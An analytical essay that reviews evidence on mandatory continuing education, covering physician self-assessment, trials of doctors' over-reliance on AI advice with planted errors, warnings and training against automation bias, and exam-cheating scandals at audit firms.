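Most medical boards let doctors choose most of their courses, which makes sense only if doctors can tell where they are weak. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an examination or an observed procedure. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one.

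In one of the studies, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint and then injected a model knee. Those who were more confident tended to perform slightly worse. In another, British family doctors with extra training in children's palliative care recognised gaps in their medical knowledge but missed 8 of their 11 most important learning needs, which were in areas such as ethics and communication. Several studies found that the least skilled doctors judged themselves least accurately.

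Doctors did better in some specialised areas, such as recognising smallpox. Many of the studies were small, used volunteers or tested trainees, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But Davis and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people who choose freely will take the courses they need. A lawyer who feels sure of spotting a fabricated citation, for example, might skip a course on AI errors. Newton and colleagues add that doctors often choose a topic because it is convenient, or because they already know it well and can earn the credit more easily.

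A Canadian trial tested what happens when doctors study subjects they would not have chosen. Sibley and colleagues randomly assigned 16 family doctors in Ontario to receive educational packages or nothing, then compared more than 4,500 episodes of care with preset standards. On topics the doctors preferred, the control group improved as much as the group with the packages, but on the other topics, care improved only among the doctors who received the packages. *The impact of continuing education on the quality of patient care*, a 1983 report of the trial, calls the topics the doctors had not preferred "mandatory".

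This trial is some of the best evidence for requiring professionals to study a particular subject. Doctors apparently keep up with what interests them anyway, so a course adds most where their interest is low. But the trial had only 16 doctors, so one or two unusual ones could have produced the result, and all of them were taking part in a study rather than facing the loss of a licence. The overall quality of care barely changed, even though tests showed that the doctors had learned the material.

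The trial also found no improvement on problems the packages didn't cover. If AI training works the same way, regulators would have to name the errors they want covered instead of just requiring an hour on technology.

Repeated testing might make people better judges of their own knowledge. Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) summarises a study of 16,751 family doctors in the same quarterly programme, whose confidence rose when they saw questions again. But the analysis focused on questions that doctors first got wrong and later got right, where more confidence is appropriate. It doesn't show that doctors became less confident when they were wrong, which is what a person checking AI output most needs.

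### Following advice and finding errors

Participants in these studies were often volunteers, and the Ontario trial is too small to show how people who resent a compulsory course would respond.

Most of the trials also did not measure whether clinicians found mistakes. Of the 292 trials in the audit review, 138 targeted prescribing and 103 targeted test ordering. Like the opioid records, these outcomes are better evidence about whether a lawyer will look up a citation than about whether she will notice an error in it.

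Suppose a lawyer's drafts contain 100 false citations over several years. She checks half of them and recognises 80% of those she checks as false, so she catches 40. If a course raised her checking by the average effect in Forsetlund and colleagues' review, she would check 57 and catch about 46. To catch many more, she would have to check nearly every citation or get better at recognising false ones. There is some hope in the reviews that courses could increase checking that much, but very little evidence on whether they improve recognition.

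## Doctors trained in AI literacy and given wrong AI advice

A trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan comes closest to testing whether AI training protects professionals from AI errors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, whereas New Jersey will require its lawyers to take just one hour on technology. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues then gave half of the doctors AI advice with planted errors. Those doctors did markedly worse than the rest, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show how much the course helped.

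### The Lahore trial

The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint of the trial, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2026. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For 22 doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The other 22 saw unaltered recommendations.

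Doctors were scored on their reasoning as well as their final answer. Under the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration, they earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed them, for their top choice and for sensible next steps. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
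|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Simple subtraction gives differences of 11.6 points for diagnostic accuracy and 14.4 for the top choice, both smaller than the adjusted differences. Even 11.6 points is more than the 8 that the team designed the trial to detect, with a planned 25 doctors in each group.

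### The loss on the flawed cases

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole gap comes from the flawed cases and is twice as large there:

loss on each flawed case = 14.0 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

The 28-point loss on the flawed cases is calculated from the average. It assumes that the bad advice didn't affect scores on the cases with sound advice, and that assumption could be wrong. A doctor who spotted a bad recommendation might have distrusted the sound one that followed. If that lowered the group's score on the sound cases by 4 points, the loss on the flawed ones would be 24 points. If spotting an error made doctors more careful and raised their score on the sound cases by 4 points, the loss would be 32. Under the original assumption, the raw gap gives a loss of 23 points instead of 28.

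Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the other 30% lost nothing, the doctors who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

By the same arithmetic, top-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was between 54% and 62%, so the doctors chose the right diagnosis more than half the time even when ChatGPT recommended a different one. Some may have caught the error because of the course, while others may have already known the disease or ignored ChatGPT.

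### Two missing groups

To find out what the course achieved, the researchers would have needed untrained doctors as well, some with sound advice and some with flawed advice. They could then have calculated:

benefit of training = loss among untrained doctors − loss among trained doctors

The trial doesn't establish whether the course helped, because we don't know how untrained doctors would have done. Trained doctors lost 28 points on each flawed case. If untrained doctors would have lost 45, the course reduced the loss by 17 points. If they would have lost 28, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 20, it made doctors more vulnerable, perhaps because lessons in prompting made them more comfortable with the tool. The trial does show that over-reliance can persist after 20 hours of training, which is a good reason not to treat a course certificate as proof that someone can catch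 AI errors.

The trial also had no group working without AI. The researchers compared flawed advice with sound advice, so some of the 28-point difference may come from doctors lacking sound advice rather than being misled. The same team's earlier trial suggests that the effect of lacking sound advice could be large.

Fifty-eight licensed doctors completed that trial after AI training. Each diagnosed up to six cases, either with GPT-4o or with conventional resources only. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

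The gain from unaltered advice in the earlier trial (27.5 points) is almost the same as the estimated loss from flawed advice in the later one (28 points). Trained doctors who get a wrong recommendation might therefore do about as badly as trained doctors with no AI. The comparison is rough, because doctors with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other, so the doctors, cases or grading must have differed, but it is still a reason to include an unaided group next time. The team designed its scoring to detect uncritical acceptance of errors, and some doctors probably did accept them, but the trial can't separate the effect of accepting errors from the effect of losing good advice.

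### Trained doctors and correct advice

The earlier trial also found that GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who were using it. The doctors must have ignored or overridden some advice that would have improved their answers, which is under-reliance. A course that only made such doctors more suspicious of AI could lower their scores.

Doctors were sometimes right to depart from the AI's advice. LUMS reports that they did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A good course would help doctors recognise such cases while leaving them willing to accept the AI's answer in the rest.

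The researchers took the earlier result as evidence of a "critical need for AI education", but it doesn't show that, because both groups had taken the training and differed only in whether they could use GPT-4o. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave US doctors access to GPT-4 without a comparable course and found no significant gain. Training could explain the difference between the two studies, but so could the newer model, or the Pakistani doctors' greater room to improve, since those without AI scored only 42.6%.

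### An old model and many errors

The researchers planted the errors in GPT-4o's advice, so the result depends on how convincing those errors looked. It therefore matters less that GPT-4o was already an old model when NEJM AI published the trial and that newer models make fewer mistakes. A newer model's real mistakes could well be harder to spot than planted ones.

The error rate is a bigger problem, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If an AI were wrong in one case out of 20 and each error lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, much less than the 27.5 points that access to the AI seemed to add. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether trained doctors are better off with AI overall.

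But rarer errors may be harder to catch. A doctor who gets a bad recommendation in every second case has more reason to become suspicious than one who has just seen 19 good ones. The trial could easily overstate the average damage from AI errors and understate the chance that a trained doctor misses a given error.

### Warning doctors about particular cases

The Lahore team assumed that trained doctors would miss errors, so its next trial tried to help them at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The rest also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating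 was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half of the estimated loss in the first trial. Both groups had taken the training, so the cues raised scores beyond any effect the training had.

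The traffic light probably worked better here than it would in a hospital. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, so three other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. They would be less likely to flag a mistake that all language models tend to make, and a green light on such an answer could make a doctor more confident in it. The researchers also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the results can't show whether doctors needed both.

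### General warnings

A warning is the simplest form of AI education, and researchers can assign it at random more easily than a 20-hour course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, randomly assigned warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, with a recommendation from a simulated AI on the screen. The AI was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and always wrong for pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

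In the first experiment, 175 university students read one of three descriptions of the AI before they began. The table compares their errors on pictures where the AI was wrong with their errors on equally difficult pictures (60% dark, 40% light) where it was right.

| Description of the AI | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice on equally hard pictures | Estimate of the AI's error rate afterwards |
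|---|---|---|---|
| No figure for accuracy | 29% | 5% | 22% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 35% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |

The hit rate rose from 71% among students given no accuracy figure to 87% among those warned that 20% of the advice was wrong. The false-alarm rate barely changed, even on the hard pictures, so the warned students were better at telling wrong advice from right and were not just rejecting more of it. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because the warned students did significantly better than those without a figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, when the unwarned students had begun to follow the AI more. The two ways of presenting the accuracy figure did not differ significantly.

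The last column gives a reason to doubt courses that mainly teach people how often AI is wrong. The students who had read nothing about accuracy made the best estimate of the AI's true error rate, which was 17%, but they also followed the most wrong advice. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes and still copied some of them.

In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning about error and bias, with no percentage, also helped. In the third, people with the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. This AI's advice was mostly correct, but the participants could do the task well by themselves, so the advice caused more errors than it prevented.

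That also limits what we can infer about professional work from the warning's effect. Students could see which colour was more common by looking carefully at the picture, so a reminder to look was enough. But a lawyer may read a case carefully and still not realise that it doesn't support the brief. The participants also read the warning just before the task, so its effect had little time to fade.

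### Practice with a system that fails

People seem to learn more from seeing automation fail than from hearing that it can. The classic experiments come from the Berlin Institute of Technology and predate language models. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal system readings, but they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

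The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half also saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults. In the test, it missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning (about 8 of 10) failed to notice, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with failures (about 2 of 11). The students who had practised had also checked more often while the system seemed to be running normally, at 19 clicks a minute against 14. The groups were tiny, but the difference in missed faults is large.

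The difference had disappeared by the second miss, which 22.2% of the warned students failed to notice. They had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from the practice. In a hospital or law firm, that first failure might harm a patient or client, which is a strong argument for letting people experience it in training.

The practice did not help students reject the false diagnosis. About three-quarters of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, 2006) found the reverse pattern. Students who had met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they checked no more than others when the aid reported nothing wrong.

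The students evidently learned to watch for the kind of failure they had seen, rather than to distrust the aid in general, although the researchers did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. A course therefore has to include each kind of error that matters, as the Ontario trial of medical education packages suggested.

Of the students who followed the false diagnosis, 20% had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong but failed to recognise what the readings showed, so more checking would not have helped them. The students who caught the error had been more thorough on earlier faults, looking at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who missed it.

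A later review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless, since Manzey's own experiments had found that practice with failures changed how people checked. Still, no experiment described here eliminated the problem. The warning that helped Vicente and Matute's students did little for the Berlin students the first time the aid gave no alert. One likely reason is that Vicente and Matute's students already had the pictures on the screen beside the AI's advice, while the Berlin students had to look for evidence when nothing prompted them to.

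### Tutorials and lessons

A tutorial can make people more resistant to AI without making them better at judging it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video on the history of AI or to play the part of a language model in training. The second group predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose responses that would earn a higher reward. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

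Taking the tutorial instead of watching the video lowered a person's odds of being persuaded by 42%. If the chatbot persuaded half of the video group, it would persuade about 37% of the tutorial group. The confidence interval is wide and nearly includes no effect.

Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the honest appeal for charity. That looks more like general resistance than better judgment, although there was some sign of better judgment too. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than those who had not ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These comparisons include only people whom the chatbot persuaded, so they lose much of the benefit of random assignment. Refusing to donate also differs from catching an error, because whether someone should give has no correct answer.

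In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy relied on AI more. Fan and colleagues' experiment makes that finding less worrying, because it raised people's self-rated AI literacy and made them harder to persuade.

Studies in schools and universities are harder to interpret. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils questioned a language model during a science task, at least in the short term. But better questions help only if pupils then reject the model's wrong answers.

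Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. All of them had attended the lecture, so this study, like the Lahore trial, had no untrained group for comparison.

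Teaching people to look for a supporting source may not solve the problem, even though it is the obvious thing to teach. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The researchers also looked at the answers on which doctor and model had disagreed:

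| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors were more willing to accept the model's answer when it came with a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and wrong answers with a plausible source may be harder to reject for other reasons. Still, a source can appear to support a wrong answer, for example when it concerns a different kind of patient, so a course that taught doctors to stop checking once they found a supporting source could increase over-reliance.

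### Experience compared with AI training

Knowledge of the subject may protect people from wrong AI advice better than knowledge of AI does. The best-known evidence is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

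Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 2026). The trainees read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. The estimate was wrong in about half of the cases.

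| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Written cases: early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Written cases: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

Experience helped in both studies, but to very different degrees. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still lost 37 points, while Turkish trainees in their fourth or fifth year lost almost nothing. The trainees probably did better because their task was easier, not because they were better reviewers. They had written reports that already described what was in the images, which is the hardest part of the job. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so a reader who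 knew what the report implied could see that they made no sense. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

The Turkish study offers some evidence that the advanced trainees were better at telling good advice from bad. They gave correct estimates a median confidence rating of 5 out of 5 and wrong ones a 1, while early trainees gave 4 and 3. General distrust of AI would have lowered both ratings. The early trainees' mistakes could also have been dangerous. When the AI rated a cancer as low risk, the share of early trainees who recommended the right next step fell from 92% to 48%.

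There were only ten trainees in each group, and a language model had written the cases. Nobody can randomly assign five years of experience, either. The advanced trainees had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, and some weaker colleagues may have left the programme before reaching that stage. Even so, several other studies agree that novices are more easily misled:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and everyone's by 13.4. Wrong feedback cost students 9.6 points, against 4.8 for the whole sample.
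- *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that automation bias in diagnosing ear infections was highest among medical students and fell steadily with clinical experience. Experienced doctors were also less likely than students to cling to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.
- Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), but time pressure increased reliance, and so did confidence in one's own decision.

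The ear-infection study is especially useful because it covers both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Experienced doctors did better on both, so stubbornness doesn't explain why they rejected more bad advice.

Professional training doesn't always have this effect. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, with help from an AI that was right four times out of five. On items where the AI was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 70% of the time and the lay people 80%, averaged over the four versions of the AI's advice. Without AI, the tutors got 52% of such items wrong and the lay people 54%, so many of these errors would have happened anyway.

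Despite their apparent advantage, the tutors were less accurate overall than the lay people. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the tutors rejected about 18% of the correct advice, while the lay people rejected about 11%. The tutors were more willing to overrule the AI but hardly any better at choosing when to do it. Without AI, they had been no more accurate than the lay people, which suggests that they had little special skill at the task to justify overruling the AI.

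## Accountants' required training hours, audit quality and cheating on tests

Auditing resembles supervising AI more than prescribing does, because auditors are paid to find errors in work that someone else produced. A company's staff prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor decides which entries to check, looks for mistakes, and gets them corrected or reports them. Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals* describes a framework, proposed by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo in 1981, in which audit quality depends on the auditor's ability to detect a problem and willingness to report it. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft needs the same ability and willingness.

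Auditing is an imperfect comparison for supervising AI outputs. The company being audited pays the auditor's fee and may resist bad news, and its managers sometimes hide errors on purpose. But accountants have worked under hours-based training requirements for decades, and audit firms in some countries publish how many hours of training their staff complete. Researchers can therefore compare training hours with audit quality, which is hard to do for lawyers.

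### Training hours and audit quality

Jo and colleagues collected the average number of continuing education hours per accountant from the annual reports of Korean audit firms. They compared them with the quality of the firms' audits of public and private companies between 2017 and 2020, a sample of 12,884 company-years. Firms whose accountants averaged more hours did better audits. The link was stronger for firms outside the Big 4 (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), especially when they audited private companies or worked in industries they did not specialise in.

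That pattern is plausible because an accountant at a small firm who is auditing an unfamiliar kind of business has fewer experienced colleagues to ask, so a course may fill a gap in their knowledge. If AI training works the same way, it may help a solo lawyer more than one at a large firm with its own research staff.

But the sample is smaller than the number of audited companies suggests, because each audit firm has one training figure per year, which all its clients share. The Big 4 therefore supply at most 16 figures over four years. The weaker result for the Big 4 might mean that extra courses add little where training is already extensive, or there might be too few figures to show an effect.

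Ocak, Ozkan and Can (2022), in *Continuing professional education and audit quality*, similarly reported that audit firms in Turkey with more training hours per employee did better audits, but they found no significant effect at the Big 4. They describe their sample as quite small, because Turkish audit firms' reports have been available only since 2013.

Researchers can rarely tell whether an audit missed an error, so they look for indirect signs. Ocak and colleagues used two. The first, discretionary accruals, is the part of a company's profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains:

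discretionary accruals = (profit − cash from operations) − the gap a statistical model predicts for a similar company

Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but collects only $6 million in cash. Some gap is normal, because companies record sales before customers pay. If the model predicts a gap of $3 million, the remaining $1 million is called discretionary. Researchers treat a large discretionary amount as a sign that managers may have manipulated the profit and that the auditor let them. But the model can be wrong about an unusual company that reported its profit honestly.

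The second sign is how often the auditor issues a modified opinion, a report that departs from the standard clean one. Researchers usually treat more modified opinions as a sign of better auditing, because auditors risk annoying a client by issuing them. Taken alone, this measure has the same flaw as a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't show how many of the modified opinions were unwarranted. Jo and colleagues report that their result held under alternative measures of audit quality, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one measure produced it.

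The Turkish study also divided training into four subject areas. The results were more robust for accounting and auditing courses and for a leftover category called "others". Some of the courses in that category may have been useful to auditors, but if training outside finance, accounting, tax and law is also associated with better audits, the number of hours may partly reflect how well a firm is run.

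### Disciplined accountants in Texas

In *Quality review, continuing professional education, experience and substandard performance*, Thomas and colleagues (1998) used the Texas accountancy board's enforcement files to compare all the CPAs the board had found in violation of competency standards between 1991 and 1995 with a random sample of other Texas CPAs. The violators had completed significantly fewer hours of relevant continuing education.

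This is in some ways better evidence than the Korean and Turkish results, because it concerns individuals instead of firm averages and a regulator had concluded that their work was substandard. But it can't show that missing courses caused the bad work, because inexperience could explain both. Most of the violators had broken the standards for government accounting and auditing, and they had significantly less relevant experience than the control group. An accountant who audits one small town a year, for example, has little reason to take courses on government accounts and little chance to practise.

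The violators and their firms had also undergone fewer quality reviews, in which other accountants examine a firm's work, and had received clean reports less often. Accountants who avoid outside scrutiny may also avoid demanding courses. Thomas and colleagues found that training, experience and review were all associated with better work, so a regulator could use the same results to argue for compulsory reviews instead of compulsory courses.

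The study's focus on relevant hours is useful because a CPA can meet an hours requirement with tax courses and learn nothing about auditing a town.

### Hours above the minimum

None of these studies measures the effect of a mandate, because their comparisons between firms depend on how far each firm chooses to exceed the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires 40 hours a year, and one firm averages 45 while another averages 70. Comparing them may show the effect of the extra 25 hours, but not of the first 40, which accountants at both firms have completed. Those 40 hours might be the most valuable if they cover the basics, or the least valuable if people take them only to keep a licence.

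The firm that pays for 70 hours probably differs in other ways too. It may hire better graduates or allow more time for each audit. Jo and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching similar companies and by looking at changes within the same audit firm over time. Looking within a firm removes the influence of lasting differences between firms, but not of other things that change at the same time as training. For example, a firm that has just had a bad inspection may add courses and extra reviewers in the same year, and any improvement due to the reviewers would then be wrongly attributed to the courses.

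Ocak and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that changes training hours but affects audit quality in no other way. Such a factor is hard to find because most things that lead a firm to train more, such as its size or wealth, also affect its audits directly.

Training that firms provide voluntarily may also be better than training they provide to meet a requirement. KPMG's US firm, for example, requires more training than the states do and designs it around the audit work its people perform. If a regulator raised the minimum from 40 hours to 60, it would force more training only on firms that had not thought the extra hours worth paying for, and many of them would buy the cheapest courses available. To measure the effect of the minimum itself, researchers would need to compare a country or state that changed it with a similar one that did not.

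The three studies still give some reason for optimism about training. Their results point in the same direction in three countries, and a mandate would probably most affect the smaller firms, which seem to benefit most from training. But the studies count each recorded hour as an hour of learning, and regulators have repeatedly found that assumption to be false.

### Passing without learning

In June 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* that KPMG's US firm would pay $50 million, partly for cheating on training. The firm's online courses ended in tests, and passing them earned credit towards the training hours that state boards require, typically 120 every three years. Employees who failed a test three times had to retake the course and could not do audit work until they passed.

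According to the SEC's order, people who had passed a test emailed pictures of their answers to colleagues or gave them printed copies. Most of those involved were junior, but partners in charge of audits also asked their subordinates for answers. Nobody reported the practice to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm began investigating.

Other employees lowered the pass mark. Until November 2015, the web link to each test contained the passing score of 70, which an auditor could replace with a smaller number. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times. Some passed with less than 25% of their answers correct, below the average score from guessing on questions with four options.

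The SEC ordered some of this training in 2017, when it settled charges that KPMG had failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. The settlement required the firm's auditors to take at least 12 hours of courses. Auditors also shared answers to the tests on those courses. Judges who order a course for lawyers who filed a fabricated citation use the same remedy, usually with less power to check what the lawyers do during the course.

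Cheating continued at EY's US firm despite repeated warnings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) describes a software flaw that let people pass a test with as little as one correct answer. More than 200 auditors exploited it between 2012 and 2015. EY disciplined them and added prominent warnings to its tests. But 49 of its auditors sent or received answer keys between 2017 and 2021 for the ethics examination that most states require for a CPA licence. Hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses, including one on judging whether differences found in an audit make a client's accounts misleading.

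When the SEC penalised KPMG in 2019, EY's US chair wrote to all staff that sharing answers was highly unethical. Still, 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys after that message. EY kept issuing warnings but added no new controls to detect the cheating. In June 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

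The other main regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign audit firms. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of KPMG* (2021) concerns KPMG Australia, which disciplined 1,131 people, or about 12% of its personnel, for sharing test answers. At least 277 had done so on tests about auditing. The firm's software recorded only when each person opened and finished a course, so it did not detect the sharing. A regulator that only counts hours would miss it too.

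The table lists cases for which there is at least a rough count of the people involved.

| Firm | Period | People involved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Australia | 2016 to early 2020 | 1,131 | $450,000 |
| EY US | 2017 to 2021 | 49 on licensing exams, hundreds on courses | $100 million |
| KPMG UK | 2018 to March 2021 | Hundreds | $2 million |
| KPMG Netherlands | October 2017 to December 2022 | More than 500 | $25 million |
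| Deloitte Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $3 million |
| PwC Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $3 million |
| EY Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $2.5 million |

The British dates come from Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Fines KPMG $7.7M in Penalties*, and the Dutch head count for KPMG comes from Ho (2024), *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*. Guo also reports that more than 1,200 people at PwC Canada shared answers, and that PwC's firms in China and Hong Kong paid a total of $7 million after more than 1,000 of their auditors cheated. Deloitte's firms in Indonesia and the Philippines paid a total of $2 million, according to PCAOB chair Erica Williams in *Chair Williams Press Conference Remarks*. The regulator sanctioned nine firms for cheating between 2021 and April 2024, and the three Dutch cases of June 2025 bring the total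 to at least 12.

The size of the penalty has depended little on how many people cheated. KPMG Australia paid about $400 for each person it disciplined, while KPMG Netherlands paid almost $50,000 for each person involved. The Australian firm reported itself within 15 days of discovering the problem. According to the PCAOB (2024), the Dutch firm repeatedly told investigators that it had known nothing before a whistleblower came forward in July 2022, although members of the two boards that reviewed those statements had shared answers themselves. The PCAOB also permanently barred the firm's former head of assurance from the audit firms it oversees. EY's $100 million penalty was also for misleading the SEC, not only for the cheating.

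Firms therefore have a strong reason to report cheating once they find it, but their employees have less reason to stop. According to KPMG Australia's statement, 46 of the 1,131 people lost pay, two partners left, and most of the others received cautions or written warnings.

People who cheat on a test may still know the material. Many of the EY staff who admitted cheating blamed their workload, and some of them might have passed honestly with another free hour. Others said they had failed the test several times. The test had correctly failed this second group, who didn't know the material, until a colleague sent them the answers.

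Cheating of this kind also limits what regulators can infer from the trials of medical courses. An auditor who can't work until she passes has a much stronger reason to fake completion than a doctor who volunteers for a trial, so the same course could teach less under a mandate than it did in the trial.

### Audit quality after the penalties

If the training tests mattered, firms where many people cheated should have done worse audits. Guo studied audits of US-listed companies between 2004 and 2023 and found no significant difference in quality between the periods when firms' staff were cheating and the periods before. The tests may have covered material that makes little difference to an audit, or the people who cheated may have learned it at work. Regulators also rarely name the people or offices involved, so the measure covered whole firms, and a drop in quality among a tenth of the staff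 could easily be hidden in a firm's average.

Guo mainly examined what happened after regulators acted, using difference-in-differences on 37,050 company-years and eight enforcement cases. Guo measured quality by how often auditors issued an adverse opinion on a client's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. On average, 6.9% of the companies received one each year. After enforcement, the punished audit firms issued more of them than other firms did.

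The size of the increase is unclear. Guo describes the effect as a 2.4% increase in the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.9% to about 7.1%. But the published equation is linear, and in a linear model a coefficient of 0.024 means an increase of 2.4 percentage points. That would raise the rate to 9.3%, about a third higher. The second reading seems more likely, and it would mean a substantial change in how auditors behave.

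More adverse opinions could mean that auditors found more problems or that they became quicker to object. Guo argues for the first explanation because clients who received adverse opinions after enforcement were more likely to correct their accounts later. This doesn't establish that auditors found more problems, because Guo compares those clients with a large group that mostly had clean opinions, and companies with weak controls are likely to need more corrections whether or not their auditor has improved. A better test would be whether adverse opinions predicted corrections more accurately after enforcement than before.

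The cause is also uncertain, because KPMG's US firm was punished for using stolen information about which of its audits the regulator would inspect. That punishment probably gave it more reason to improve its audits than the punishment for cheating did. KPMG and EY probably account for many of the affected audits in a sample of US-listed companies, so the study can't isolate the effect of punishing people for cheating on training tests.

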